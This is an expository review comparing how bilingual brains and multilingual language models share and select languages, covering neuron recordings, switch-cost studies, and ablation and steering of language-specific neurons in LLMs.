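Dolan (2026) reports in *Bilingual brains use a shared neural map to translate meaning across languages* that all four patients listened to about two hours of matched stories and podcasts. Two of them also read 99 short phrases aloud and talked with native speakers of each language.

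The researchers first looked for translation neurons, which would respond similarly to "earth" and "tierra". They found some, but usually only a few in every hundred. Most neurons responded to one set of meanings in English and a largely unrelated set in Spanish.

Nearly the same neurons contributed to both languages, and to nearly the same degree, so the patients did not have separate English cells and Spanish cells. The researchers also treated the response of all the recorded neurons to a word as a point in space, and found that the distances between words followed the same pattern in both languages. If the points for "cat" and "dog" were close together, so were those for "gato" and "perro".

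### How different responses can give the same distances

Suppose two neurons fire at these rates, in spikes per second (the numbers are invented):

| English word | Neuron A | Neuron B | Spanish word | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 6 | 1 | gato | 1 | 2 |
| dog | 6 | 2 | perro | 2 | 2 |
| star | 2 | 1 | estrella | 1 | 6 |
| galaxy | 2 | 2 | galaxia | 2 | 6 |

In English, neuron A separates animals from things in space, and neuron B separates the two words in each pair. In Spanish, the neurons have swapped roles. Neither neuron's responses to the English words are correlated with its responses to the Spanish ones. But the distances between words are the same:

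*d*(cat, star) = √[(6 − 2)² + (1 − 1)²] = 4

*d*(gato, estrella) = √[(1 − 1)² + (2 − 6)²] = 4

"Cat" and "dog" are 1 apart, as are "gato" and "perro". The Spanish pattern is the English one rotated by 90 degrees. Yan and colleagues describe the languages as having different readout axes. In the example, another brain region could distinguish animals from stars using neuron A in English, but would need neuron B in Spanish. Yan and colleagues suggest this difference may help keep the languages from interfering with each other.

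Someone who knew only the first three pairs of words could work out the rotation. Neuron A's Spanish rate equals neuron B's English rate, and neuron B's Spanish rate is 8 minus neuron A's English rate. "Galaxia" should therefore produce rates of 2 and 6, which it does. The researchers used the same method with real neurons, rotating the English responses to predict the response to a Spanish word they had left out.

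The evidence that the languages share cells comes from a separate measurement of how much each neuron contributed to each language. The distances alone don't show which neurons a language uses, because they could be identical even if Spanish used two other neurons, C and D, while A and B stayed silent.

Matching distances don't show that the languages share one store of meanings either. *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026) compares brain scans across Chinese, English and French. In one dataset, the researchers fitted a model to one person's responses in one language and compared its predictions with a group's average response in another language. If different people's brains have similar maps of meaning, two separate stores in one person's brain could have similar maps too, because the similarities between things, such as cats and dogs, don't depend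 on what they are called.

The Cell study is also limited by its sample of only four people and its use of two related languages, English and Spanish. One patient was under general anaesthesia, after surgeons had removed part of the temporal lobe. That patient's data largely matched the others', which is not entirely reassuring, because someone under anaesthesia presumably can't understand a podcast. The distances might partly reflect simpler properties that translations share. For example, "and" and "y" are both short and very common.

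Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) reports a similar result for two unrelated languages. English–Chinese bilinguals read stories in both languages while in a brain scanner. Their representations of meaning were largely the same, with finer differences between the languages. But a scanner can't show whether single neurons responded differently.

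The hippocampus may also not be where people store words. People who lose it on both sides struggle to form new memories but can still hold a conversation. In *Single neuron recordings of bilinguals performing in a continuous recognition memory task*, five Spanish–English bilinguals judged whether they had already seen a word in either language. Neurons in the left hippocampus fired more when a word was repeated in the other language, and those in the right hippocampus fired more when it was repeated in the same one. Some of the activity researchers record there may therefore reflect memory of having seen a word.

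### When one language stops working

Recordings show which cells respond to a language, but not whether a speaker needs those cells. Brain damage provides evidence about that. Aphasia, a loss of language ability after an injury such as a stroke, doesn't always affect both of a bilingual person's languages equally. *Navigating the Complexity of Bilingual Aphasia* describes cases that range from equal impairment in both languages to the preservation of only one. One language can also recover much earlier than the other. The review concludes that the two languages share brain tissue but use it differently.

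Surgeons can temporarily reproduce the effects of such damage. When they operate near language areas, they may wake the patient, apply a weak current to one spot on the brain's surface at a time, and ask the patient to name pictures. In 1978, George Ojemann and Harry Whitaker reported that the current disrupted naming in both languages at some sites and in only one at others. In *Human Temporal Cortical Single Neuron Activity during Language* (2013), Ojemann reviews recordings from single neurons during awake operations and concludes that individual neurons belong to different networks for naming in different languages.

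However, a bilingual speaker can lose the use of a language without losing the language itself. She has to select one language and keep the other from intruding. If brain damage impairs this control, she may be unable to speak a language even though she still knows its words.

In 1982, Michel Paradis and colleagues described a French–Arabic bilingual whose ability to speak each language came and went from day to day. She still understood both, and could translate into the language she couldn't speak spontaneously. Difficulty controlling her languages explains this case much better than loss of the languages themselves, since brain damage doesn't destroy French words one day and restore them the next.

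The same objection applies to electrical stimulation, which could disrupt the selection of Spanish without affecting Spanish words. A weaker language may also be easier to disrupt. Surgeons have time to test only a few pictures at each site, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### Neurons that fire for one language

Each layer of a language model includes a feed-forward block, which computes thousands of intermediate numbers from a hidden state and uses them to update that state. Each of these numbers is called a neuron. It passes through a function that pushes most negative values close to zero, so researchers can describe a neuron as active or inactive.

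Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, looked for language-specific neurons in four models, using text in 21 languages. They used a method called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. It records how often each neuron is active in each language, *A*(language), and turns these frequencies into shares:

*q*(language) = *A*(language) / Σ *A*(language), summed over all languages

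*H* = −Σ *q*(language) log₂ *q*(language)

If a neuron is active for 45% of German tokens, 3% of English ones and 2% of French ones, the shares are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and the entropy *H* is 0.57 bits. A neuron equally active in all three languages would have an entropy of 1.58 bits. The researchers discarded neurons that were rarely active in any language and, from the rest, kept those with the lowest entropy.

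In Llama-3.1-8B, most of these neurons were in layers 17 to 28 of 32. The number of neurons for a language did not reliably indicate how proficient the model was likely to be in it. With the strictest cut-off, there were 269 neurons for French, 681 for Chinese and 1,492 for Tibetan, although the model's training data presumably contained very little Tibetan. Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, most of each language's set.

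Some of these neurons may respond to a writing system more than to a language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compares neurons selected using normal text with neurons selected using shuffled text. Ablating the neurons in both sets did the most damage, and in Hindi it seemed to disrupt how the models put pieces of words together. Ablating the neurons selected only with normal text had weaker effects, and slightly improved the models' predictions in English and French.

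### Switching the output language

Gurgurov and colleagues then tried to make Llama-3.1 answer in a language they chose. They asked it six simple questions, such as "What is your name?", in each of the 21 languages. They turned off the neurons for the question's language and turned on those for the target language by adding each neuron's average activation in that language. A separate program identified the language of each answer.

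For the most selective 5% of neurons, the table compares this with two alternatives: replacing each neuron's activation with a fixed value, and adding a steering vector like those described earlier.

| Method | Target language turned on | Question's language also turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Add average activations | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Replace activations | 32.8% | 42.8% |
| Add a steering vector | 37.5% | 51.2% |

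The best method therefore worked a little more than half the time, and less often for languages that were probably rare in the training text. The score measures only which language an answer is in, and Gurgurov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not closely examine the quality of the answers.

The content of some answers also suited the new language. When the researchers asked in Russian where the model was from and forced it to answer in German, it said it came from Germany. When they asked its name in French and forced it to answer in Korean, it gave a Korean name. A model that has begun to write in German tends to continue with whatever is likely in German text, so these answers don't show that the neurons themselves represent Germany or Korean names.

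The researchers also asked 70 questions in English while turning off the neurons for one language after another. Without the English neurons, the model sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian. When they turned off the French neurons as well, it mostly switched to Russian. Some answers stayed in English throughout.

If the Spanish answers were sensible, the model could still understand English questions after losing its English neurons. Like Paradis's patient, it would have lost the use of a language for speaking without losing its knowledge of the language. (The next section discusses neurons linked to unwanted switches between languages.)

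### Testing what an ablation removes

In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) tested whether models need such neurons to answer questions in a language. They gave Llama-2-7B multiple-choice tests, on which a model that could read Vietnamese but not write it could still do well.

They compared the neurons that LAPE selects with neurons they chose by relevance. To measure relevance, they traced the model's output scores back through the layers and estimated how much each neuron contributed. They chose neurons whose contributions were unusually concentrated in a few texts in one language but not in other languages. They then silenced each set and, as a control, the same number of random neurons.

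| Neurons silenced | English test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 37.2% |
| English, by LAPE | 45.8% | 37.1% |
| Vietnamese, by LAPE | 45.5% | 38.3% |
| English, by relevance | 34.8% | 28.1% |
| Vietnamese, by relevance | 35.2% | 22.3% |
| Random, control for English | 42.5% | 36.8% |
| Random, control for Vietnamese | 44.9% | 36.0% |

Silencing the LAPE neurons made almost no difference and did less harm than silencing random ones. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) therefore notes that a neuron's preference for a language doesn't make it necessary for that language. LAPE neurons could still matter for choosing the output language, especially since most of them are in the later layers of newer models.

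The neurons selected by relevance did matter, but Le and Li's claim that they are selective is less convincing. A standard test for such claims comes from neuropsychology. If a patient loses Spanish but keeps English, Spanish may simply have been the weaker language and so more vulnerable to any damage. If another patient loses English but keeps Spanish, a general difference in vulnerability can't explain both cases. Neuropsychologists call this pair of cases a double dissociation and have traditionally treated it as evidence for separate systems.

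Le and Li's results barely form a double dissociation, and only when measured in percentage points. Silencing the English neurons lowered the English score by 11.0 points and the Vietnamese score by 9.1. Silencing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese score by 14.9 points and the English score by 10.6. But the questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%, and the model started not far above that. Silencing the English neurons removed 53% of the model's lead over guessing in English and 75% in Vietnamese, so by this measure they mattered more for Vietnamese.

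The two tests also contain different questions, so a difference between the scores could come from the subject matter. Giving the model the same questions in both languages would avoid this problem. For Chinese, silencing the neurons selected by relevance lowered the score to 33.1%, while silencing random neurons lowered it to 31.7%.

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) ablates parameters instead of neurons. The researchers fine-tuned copies of each model on English, Chinese or French to find out which parameters mattered for each language. They then set the top 1% of either the shared or the language-specific parameters to zero. Removing language-specific parameters impaired next-word prediction more selectively than removing shared ones. However, next-word prediction also depends on choosing the right language,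 so we can't tell from this result whether the models lost knowledge of a language or control over which language they use.

### Why a double dissociation isn't enough

Even a perfect double dissociation wouldn't show that two languages use separate neurons. In the earlier example, both languages use neurons A and B. Suppose the task is to decide whether each word names an animal. If neuron A stops working, neuron B still responds to the English words at rates of 1, 2, 1 and 2, which can't separate animals from stars, and to the Spanish words at rates of 2, 2, 6 and 6, which can. If neuron B stops working instead, the task can be done in English but not in Spanish.

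This double dissociation occurs even though the two languages share all of their neurons and have the same geometry, because each language uses the neurons in a different direction. David Plaut made a related point in 1995 with a neural network that read words. Damage to one part of the network impaired its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage to another part had the opposite effect, although neither part was dedicated to either kind of word.

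Double dissociations can also arise by chance. Among hundreds of patients, some will do unusually badly in one language and some in the other, and doctors are most likely to write up those cases. The problem could be worse in models, because a researcher can try thousands of ablations. But researchers can also run controls that are impossible in people. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) compares each ablation with five random selections of neurons. It also finds that removing parts of whole hidden states can damage general performance, not just grammar.

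To learn whether an ablation has removed knowledge of French, researchers need to test understanding separately from output. They could ask the ablated model questions in French and have it answer in English. If it answers correctly but can no longer write French, the ablation has removed something the model needs to produce French, and most of its knowledge of the language may be intact. If it also fails these questions but answers them correctly when they are asked in English, a loss of knowledge becomes more likely.

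### Shared middle layers

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, traced how models get from shared representations to words in a particular language. A cross-layer transcoder is a simpler substitute for a model's feed-forward blocks. It uses features, as a sparse autoencoder does, but each feature can contribute to every later layer as well as its own:

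*z*ₗ = ReLU(*E*ₗ*h*ₗ + *b*ₗ)

output of the block at layer *m* ≈ Σ *D*ₗ→ₘ *z*ₗ + *c*ₘ, summed over layers *l* up to *m*

Here *h*ₗ is the input to the feed-forward block at layer *l*, and *z*ₗ lists how active each feature is. ReLU turns negative values into zero. The matrix *E*ₗ detects features, *D*ₗ→ₘ determines what they contribute to layer *m*, and *b*ₗ and *c*ₘ are constants. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each feature contributes to later features and to the model's answer.

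Harrasse and colleagues trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. They scored each feature by entropy, as LAPE does, but they also looked at high scores, which indicate features active in many languages. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end. A 4-layer model did not show this pattern.

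They also trained a 12-layer model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. It showed the same pattern, with the most sharing in layers 5 and 6. Because this model was trained without English, it is better evidence against a necessary English pivot than anything the logit lens can provide. A model trained mostly on English may still use English as a pivot, and the features of the other languages did overlap more with English ones as the share of English in training increased.

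A feature with a high score may not represent a shared concept, because it could respond to something simple that occurs in every language, such as punctuation. The attribution graphs are more informative because they show which features contributed to a particular answer. The features in these graphs also formed multilingual groups in the middle layers. But a graph describes the transcoder, which only approximates the model, and researchers remove weaker features to make the graph readable.

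Near the output, a few features were active for between half and nearly all of the tokens in a single language. Turning off the features for one language and turning on those for another made words in the new language much more likely, but getting exactly the right word usually required further changes. In models trained mostly on English, English had fewer of these features than other languages did, perhaps because it was the default and needed less of a signal.

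In 2025, Anthropic reported similar results from attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models. When researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while features closer to the output were specific to each language. Replacing the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym" changed the answers in all three languages, and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. The shared features still had more direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

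### What it means for languages to be shared

Whether two languages are shared or separate depends on whether researchers compare units, directions, geometry or function. The hippocampal neurons were the same for both languages, and the distances between words were similar, but the directions differed. Even for units, the answer can depend on what the brain is processing. In *Shared and language-specific phonological processing in the human temporal lobe*, eight Spanish–English bilinguals listened to speech in both languages. Responses to speech sounds were significantly correlated between the languages at 64 of 67 electrodes, though each electrode picks up many cells at once.

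Models may share units for concepts more fully than the hippocampus does. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) scored how well each neuron in BLOOM predicted whether a sentence contained one of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake". The sets of neurons that predicted a concept in different languages became more similar during training. Late in training, activating neurons identified from Spanish text could make BLOOM write English text about the concept. The sentences in each language were translations of the same English originals, so other words in them could account for some of the similarity, but that doesn't explain why activating the neurons identified from Spanish produced relevant English text.

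A brain cell is a physical unit, unlike a single dimension of a model's hidden state. Researchers could rotate all the dimensions and adjust the surrounding weights without changing what the model does, so it means little to ask whether two languages share dimension 1,027. Neurons in the feed-forward blocks are more comparable to brain cells because the model applies an activation function to each one separately.

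Comparisons of geometry avoid this problem because rotation doesn't change distances. Yan and colleagues compared hippocampal responses with mBERT and found similar distances between words in both. They also found that mBERT, like the hippocampus, had a shared geometry with different readout axes. But mBERT was more sensitive to spelling, so "universe" and "universo" were close partly because they look alike.

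## The cost of switching languages

The patient Paradis described knew French and Arabic but could not always speak the right one. Healthy bilinguals rarely have this problem, even though both of their languages seem to be active when they use only one. Psychologists have studied how they avoid using the wrong language by having them switch languages on command and timing the delay.

In *Bilingual language switching in naming*, Meuter and Allport (1999) had bilinguals name numerals in their first or second language. The language changed unpredictably, and a colour on the screen showed which one to use. People were slower when the language had just changed, a delay called the switch cost. Surprisingly, they took longer to switch into their stronger language than into their weaker one.

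These invented response times, in milliseconds, show how researchers calculate the cost:

| Language of the response | Same language as before | Language has changed | Switch cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 840 | 960 | 120 |
| Weaker | 850 | 910 | 60 |

The asymmetry is 120 − 60 = 60 milliseconds. The person is also slower overall in the stronger language, averaging 900 milliseconds over both kinds of trial, compared with 880 in the weaker one. Researchers call this a reversed dominance effect, because people who name things in one language at a time are usually faster in their stronger language.

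### How inhibition could cause the asymmetry

Green, who later helped to defend the Revised Hierarchical Model, had proposed an explanation in 1998. In his inhibitory control model, people speak one language by suppressing the other. Suppose a Dutch speaker with weaker English has to name the numeral 5 in English:

1. The numeral activates both "vijf" and "five". "Vijf" is more active because her Dutch is stronger.
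2. A task schema, which is a kind of mental program for speaking English, suppresses words that carry a Dutch label. It reacts to how active they are, so it has to suppress Dutch strongly.
3. She says "five", but the suppression takes time to wear off.
4. If the next numeral calls for Dutch, she has to overcome this suppression, and she responds slowly.
5. When she switches from Dutch to English, she has less to overcome, because English was never active enough to need much suppression.

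To explain reversed dominance, researchers suggest that people also inhibit their stronger language throughout a mixed block of trials, to make both languages about equally available, and sometimes inhibit it too much.

### What 73 studies show

Later experiments did not always find the asymmetry, as Bobb and Wodniecka (2013), in *Language switching in picture naming*, pointed out. Gade, Declerck and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Evidence for Asymmetrical Switch Costs and Reversed Language Dominance Effects*, then combined 73 studies. They took the average response times from 239 experimental conditions and fitted a Bayesian mixed model, which estimates effects across all the studies while allowing the studies to differ:

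response time = β₀ + β₁*L* + β₂*T* + β₃*LT* + differences between studies

*L* is −1 for the dominant language and 1 for the other. *T* is −1 if the language stays the same and 1 if it changes. The switch cost is therefore 2(β₂ − β₃) in the dominant language and 2(β₂ + β₃) in the other. The asymmetry is the first minus the second, or −4β₃.

The estimates were 27.1 for β₂ and −3.0 for β₃, which give an average switch cost of about 54 milliseconds, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) of 43 to 65. The asymmetry is about 12 milliseconds, but its interval runs from −11 to 34, and a model without asymmetry fitted the data equally well.

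Gade and colleagues also looked for conditions under which the asymmetry would appear. They took into account how balanced people's two languages were, analysed only experiments with cues, and then only those that gave people little or no time to prepare. The interval for the asymmetry included zero in every analysis.

They also found no general reversed dominance effect, though the evidence here is less clear. They describe such effects as absent, but their estimates for the 78 conditions with little or no preparation time show a reliable difference of about 18 milliseconds between the languages. Judging by how they coded the languages, people were slower in the dominant one. Naming was also slower in the dominant language in about four-fifths of the cued picture-naming studies with younger adults that Goldrick and Gollan gathered for a 2023 meta-analysis.

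A small average asymmetry may well exist too. The analysis used average response times, which vary a lot between experiments for other reasons, so it could have missed an effect of 10 or 15 milliseconds. But an effect this small and variable can't settle a dispute about mechanisms. Gade and colleagues conclude that both effects can help develop theories but not test them, and that neither should count as strong support for any particular theory.

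When reversed dominance does appear, its size doesn't show how much a speaker is suppressing a language. Declerck, Kleinman and Gollan (2020), in *Which bilinguals reverse language dominance and why?*, analysed picture naming by more than 400 Spanish–English bilinguals. In mixed blocks, participants on average named pictures equally fast in both languages. More balanced bilinguals showed more reversal, which seems to contradict the inhibition account, because they should have less need to suppress either language.

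The comparison changes when it accounts for people's speed in each language separately. Suppose an unbalanced bilingual is 120 milliseconds faster in English when she uses one language at a time, but only 10 milliseconds faster in a mixed block. Her English advantage has shrunk by 110 milliseconds without reversing. A balanced bilingual might go from 20 milliseconds faster in English to 20 milliseconds slower, which is a reversal but a change of only 40 milliseconds. Declerck and colleagues found this pattern in the 286 people who had also done single-language blocks, and they consider it evidence for inhibition after all.

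### Switching freely

Bilinguals don't seem to find it difficult to switch languages in conversation, which suggests that the laboratory task itself may cause some of the switch cost. A coloured frame has no natural connection to a language, so people have to remember which language it stands for. In 2017, Esti Blanco-Elorrieta and Liina Pylkkänen cued Arabic–English bilinguals with faces that suggested a language, and the switch cost disappeared.

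Other natural cues have had weaker effects. When Liu, Timmer and colleagues used faces as cues with Chinese–English bilinguals in 2019, the cost of switching into Chinese shrank, but the cost of switching into English did not. For Polish–English bilinguals, hearing "Co?" or "What?" instead of a high or low tone reduced the cost from 100 milliseconds to 58. The asymmetry also tends to appear when people are using mostly one language and to disappear when they are using both.

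Blanco-Elorrieta and Caramazza (2021), in *A common selection mechanism at each linguistic level*, review experiments in which people could choose which language to use for each picture. The switch cost and its asymmetry disappeared, and people were fastest when they could mix languages as they liked. But people probably switch when the word in the other language comes to mind first, so these experiments may compare unusually easy switches with ordinary repetitions.

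Natural switches can also follow a delay without causing it. In an example from Blanco-Elorrieta and Caramazza, someone speaking English can't think of "butterfly", hesitates, and says "papillon" instead. She hesitates and switches because she can't find the English word.

### Speaking without suppression

Blanco-Elorrieta and Caramazza argue that bilinguals don't need to suppress a language at all. Words in both languages become active, and the speaker produces the most active one:

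activation = usual frequency + recent use + fit with the message + context

The context includes which language the listener understands. If the listener knows only English, every English word gets a boost, which is usually enough for the speaker to choose it over its translation. If the listener knows both languages, words in both get the same boost, and the speaker chooses the one that is more familiar or fits the message better. The same mechanism could explain how someone chooses between formal and casual words in one language. A separate monitoring process can still stop a wrong word before the speaker says it.

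Two results are difficult to explain if switch costs come from suppressing a whole language. The switch cost disappears when people always name each picture in the same language, even though they still switch languages between pictures. The asymmetry can also appear within one language when people switch between words that come to mind quickly and words that come to mind slowly. It is hard to see how the mind could label all the quick words and suppress them as a group.

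Alternatively, people may prepare both responses and then choose between them. If a word in the stronger language is ready before they have adjusted to the new cue, they may block it as a precaution and then have to retrieve it again. This would slow switches into the stronger language without any lasting suppression of it.

The asymmetry can appear even when people aren't choosing between responses. In *Asymmetrical switch costs in bilingual language production induced by reading words*, French–English bilinguals read a word in French or English and then named a picture. The naming language didn't change from trial to trial. They were slower to name pictures in French after reading an English word than after a French one. When they named pictures in English, the language of the word made no difference.

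Gade and colleagues think the best evidence for inhibition comes from experiments with three languages. People are slower to return to a language they have just left (say, German, English, German) than to switch into one they used longer ago (French, English, German). If recent use only made a language more active, returning to German should be easier. People may therefore suppress languages in some situations, even though the asymmetry between switching into a stronger and a weaker language is poor evidence for inhibition.

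### What models have instead of reaction times

A standard model doesn't slow down for difficult words, so researchers can't measure a delay when the language changes. They have to use another measure, and each alternative needs its own linking hypothesis.

| Measure | Linking hypothesis | What else could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the word at a switch | A less expected word is harder to process | How often people make that switch in the training text |
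| Accuracy on mixed-language questions | Handling two languages interferes with the task | An unfamiliar kind of prompt, or poor knowledge of one language |
| Output in the wrong language | The model has failed to select the right language | Unclear instructions, or mistakes in identifying the language |

Surprisal could easily differ by switch direction because of how people write, even if control plays no part. German speakers use English words online more often than English speakers use German ones. A model trained on such text might therefore assign lower surprisal to a switch from German into English than to the reverse. If English is the model's dominant language, this asymmetry would be the opposite of the one Meuter and Allport found in people.

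### Natural and altered code-switching

Sterner and Teufel (2025), in *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching*, tested whether models predict switches between languages at the same places where bilingual people make them. They collected sentences that mix two languages, mostly from Twitter, and altered a copy of each by translating a word next to the switch. For example, "maybe etwas leiser singen" (maybe sing a bit more quietly) became "maybe a little leiser singen". They covered 11 language pairs, with up to 1,000 sentences for each.

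Both versions switch languages the same number of times, so any general difficulty of switching should largely cancel out. The test therefore measures whether a switch comes at a natural place, not how difficult switching is.

Bilingual participants had to pick which of two sentences another bilingual had produced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For German and English, five participants were right between 76% and 85% of the time. The researchers then checked whether models gave the original sentence a higher probability than the alternative. The largest model, Llama-3.1 with 405 billion parameters, did so for 74.8% of the German–English pairs, and the smaller Llama models did so for 63% to 73%.

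The largest model also shared some of the human judges' mistakes. In 22 pairs, all three judges preferred the altered version, and the model usually gave that version a higher probability too. This suggests that the model has learned something about what bilinguals find natural, and is not just recognising sentences from its training data.

Performance did not improve with model size for Chinese and English. Sterner and Teufel suggest this may be because the two languages have different scripts and share no tokens. The automatic process that produced the altered sentences also made mistakes. When one of the researchers checked 100 German–English pairs, only 84 contained genuine, understandable code-switching, and about three-quarters of those made a fair comparison.

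Another difficulty is that the probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so replacing a German word with an English one that takes fewer tokens could make the whole sentence more probable. Sterner and Teufel didn't correct for length because earlier work had found that doing so didn't help. Reporting the results separately for each direction of translation would show whether models assign higher probability to whichever version has more English.

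### When a model slips into the wrong language

Models also switch languages when users don't want them to, which researchers call language confusion. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) gave Llama-3-8B questions in 15 languages, each of which it should have answered in the language of the question. On average, 40% of the lines it wrote were in the right language, with nearly 100% for English and 15% for Hindi. A version of the model with additional multilingual training reached 98%.

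The researchers replaced the first token in the wrong language, which they call the confusion point, with the token that the multilingual version produced there. They then let the original model continue, and the share of lines in the right language rose from 40% to 73%. Much of the problem therefore comes from a single wrong token, after which the model continues in that token's language. A person who says a word in the wrong language can notice and go back, but a model that generates text in the usual way can't delete a token it has already written.

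Nie and colleagues applied the tuned lens just before the confusion point to find where the wrong choice arises. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers whether or not the model answered in the right language. In the last few layers, the target language overtook English in successful answers but not in the others.

The end of this pattern is unsurprising, because a model that is about to write an English word must favour English at its final layer. The more useful result is that the cases look similar until then, which suggests that the model settles the language late. (The tuned lens of Bayazit and colleagues returned much less English, so the English in the middle layers may partly depend on the lens.)

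Nie and colleagues next estimated how much each neuron contributed to the wrong token *w*. If *h* is the hidden state without the neuron's contribution *v*, the neuron's importance is

importance = log P(*w* | *h* + *v*) − log P(*w* | *h*)

Most of the important neurons were in the last layers. The researchers then tried three ways of choosing 100 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons to set to zero. The percentages are averages over the 14 languages other than English.

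| How they chose the 100 neurons | Lines in the right language |
|---|---|
| No neurons changed | 35.7% |
| Most often among the important ones | 35.8% |
| Highest total importance | 67.1% |
| Largest fall in importance after multilingual training | 77.8% |

The edit did little harm on other tasks. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on a multilingual reasoning test and by 0.2 points on judging whether text was positive or negative. Editing neurons chosen with one set of questions also worked on another set. But the best method needs a second version of the model that already has the desired behaviour, and it still left most of the Korean lines in the wrong language.

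### Retraining the last layers

*LinguaMap* measures whether a model answers in the right language separately from whether its answer is correct. Its tests of Qwen-3-32B and BLOOM include school and university exam questions in six languages. When the instructions and questions were in the same language, Qwen answered 52% of the questions correctly and used the intended language 45% of the time. When the instructions were in English and the questions in another language, its accuracy rose to 61%, but it used the language of the question only 8% of the time.

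Some of these answers may not be failures of control, since a reply in English can be reasonable when someone gives instructions in English and then asks a question in French. The 45% is harder to explain this way, because those prompts gave the model less reason to answer in English.

The logit lens showed mostly English in Qwen until about layer 55 of 64. The researchers therefore retrained only its last two layers, about 5% of its parameters, on business questions with answers in the language of the question. On other subjects, when the instructions were in English, Qwen then used the language of the question 99.6% of the time and got 74% of the answers right. When they retrained the whole model, the figures were 99.9% and 79%. When they retrained randomly chosen layers instead, accuracy fell to under 2%.

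This shows that changing the last layers is enough to correct the language, which fits the results of Nie and colleagues. But the problem may start earlier, and the changed layers may only be compensating for it.

BLOOM's results make it harder to blame wrong-language answers on English in the middle layers. When questions and instructions were in the same language, the lens showed very little English at any layer, yet 32% of BLOOM's answers were not in the intended language. The language-identification program may have misjudged some short answers, but BLOOM's mistakes don't seem to come from a failure to suppress English.

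### Does a model need to inhibit English?

It is tempting to describe a successful answer in Chinese as one in which the model inhibits English. But the output step already makes words compete. If *s* is a word's score, then

P(Chinese word) / P(English word) = exp(*s*_Chinese − *s*_English)

Suppose the English word has a score of 5 and the Chinese word has a score of 4, which makes the English word about 2.7 times as probable. Adding 2 to the Chinese score (6 against 5) or subtracting 2 from the English score (4 against 3) would make the Chinese word about 2.7 times as probable as the English one. English would become less probable even if the model only boosted Chinese, so a fall in the probability of English in the last layers is not evidence of inhibition.

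Competition also explains why a model makes more mistakes when its output is more random. Developers control the randomness with a setting called temperature. The model divides every score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. If a Korean word scores 2 points higher than an English one, it is about 17 times as probable at a temperature of 0.7, but only about 5 times as probable at 1.2.

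Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, found a large effect of this kind in OLMo2-7B. The average share of its sentences that were almost entirely in Korean, as they should have been, fell from 94% at a temperature of 0.7 to 30% at 1.2. Lee and colleagues blame the lack of a training penalty for mixing languages. As evidence, they show that a smaller model got better during training at predicting text that mixes Korean with another language, just as it did with pure Korean. But any model learning the words of both languages should improve on both kinds of text. The more relevant test is whether the model still assigns mixed text a lower probability than pure Korean.

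They then trained the models with an explicit penalty for answers in the wrong language, which raised OLMo2's score at 1.2 to 99%. However, ordinary training on correct Korean answers worked about as well, so the models didn't need separate training to suppress English. Ordinary training also makes English words less probable, but only because the probabilities must add up to 1.

Inhibition isn't needed to explain the experiment by Nie and colleagues either. They weakened a competing word by removing neurons that had been adding to its score, but the unedited model may have no mechanism that does this. In the small models studied by Harrasse and colleagues, English had fewer output features than other languages, which fits a boost for the other languages better than suppression of English.

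Researchers could compare the two explanations by including tokens that belong to no language, such as digits. As a model moves towards a Chinese answer, the scores of Chinese words should rise relative to those of digits if the model boosts Chinese, and the scores of English words should fall relative to those of digits if it inhibits English. A model could do both. The test would need tokens about equally plausible in the context, and researchers would also have to trace which components change the scores, because a later layer can cancel what an earlier one adds.

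Human inhibition is also supposed to be stronger against a stronger language and to last after a switch. In a standard model, a lasting effect could only come from earlier text in the same prompt. The three-language experiment would test for lasting inhibition better than the asymmetry would. Researchers could compare the surprisal of the same German word when it ends a list that goes from German to English to German and when it ends one that goes from French to English to German. If inhibition lasts, surprisal should be higher in the first list. Lower surprisal seems more likely, because a text that has already contained German is likely to contain more.

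Until such a test succeeds, competition between outputs is the simpler explanation for what models do. The history of switch costs is also a reason to be careful with any new sign of language control in models. Results already differ between models and between language pairs, so researchers would need to find an asymmetry across many models, tokenisers and language pairs before using it to choose between theories.

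## Bilingual inner speech and the language of model reasoning

People often ask bilinguals which language they think in. Experiments on switching can't answer this, because they time words spoken aloud. Psychologists come closer to an answer by studying inner speech. *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) defines this as the experience of language without audible speech, and avoids the term "thinking" as too loose.

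Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, looks like inner speech that anyone can read. Some models switch languages partway through a trace, but this does not necessarily mean that they think in whichever language they are writing.

### What people report

The simplest way to study inner speech is to ask people about it. In *Bilingual cogito*, Hammer (2019) surveyed 149 Polish–English bilinguals living in Britain and interviewed 14 of them. Those who had adapted more to British life, had mostly English-speaking social networks and planned to stay in Britain used more English in their inner speech. Causation could run in either direction, since someone who already talks to herself in English may find it easier to make English-speaking friends.

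Bilingual speakers usually favor their stronger language in inner speech. Vaid and Menon (2000) surveyed 552 Spanish–English college students in the United States. Of those stronger in English, 71% said they thought to themselves only in English. Those stronger in Spanish were almost evenly split between thinking only in Spanish (43%) and using both languages (44%).

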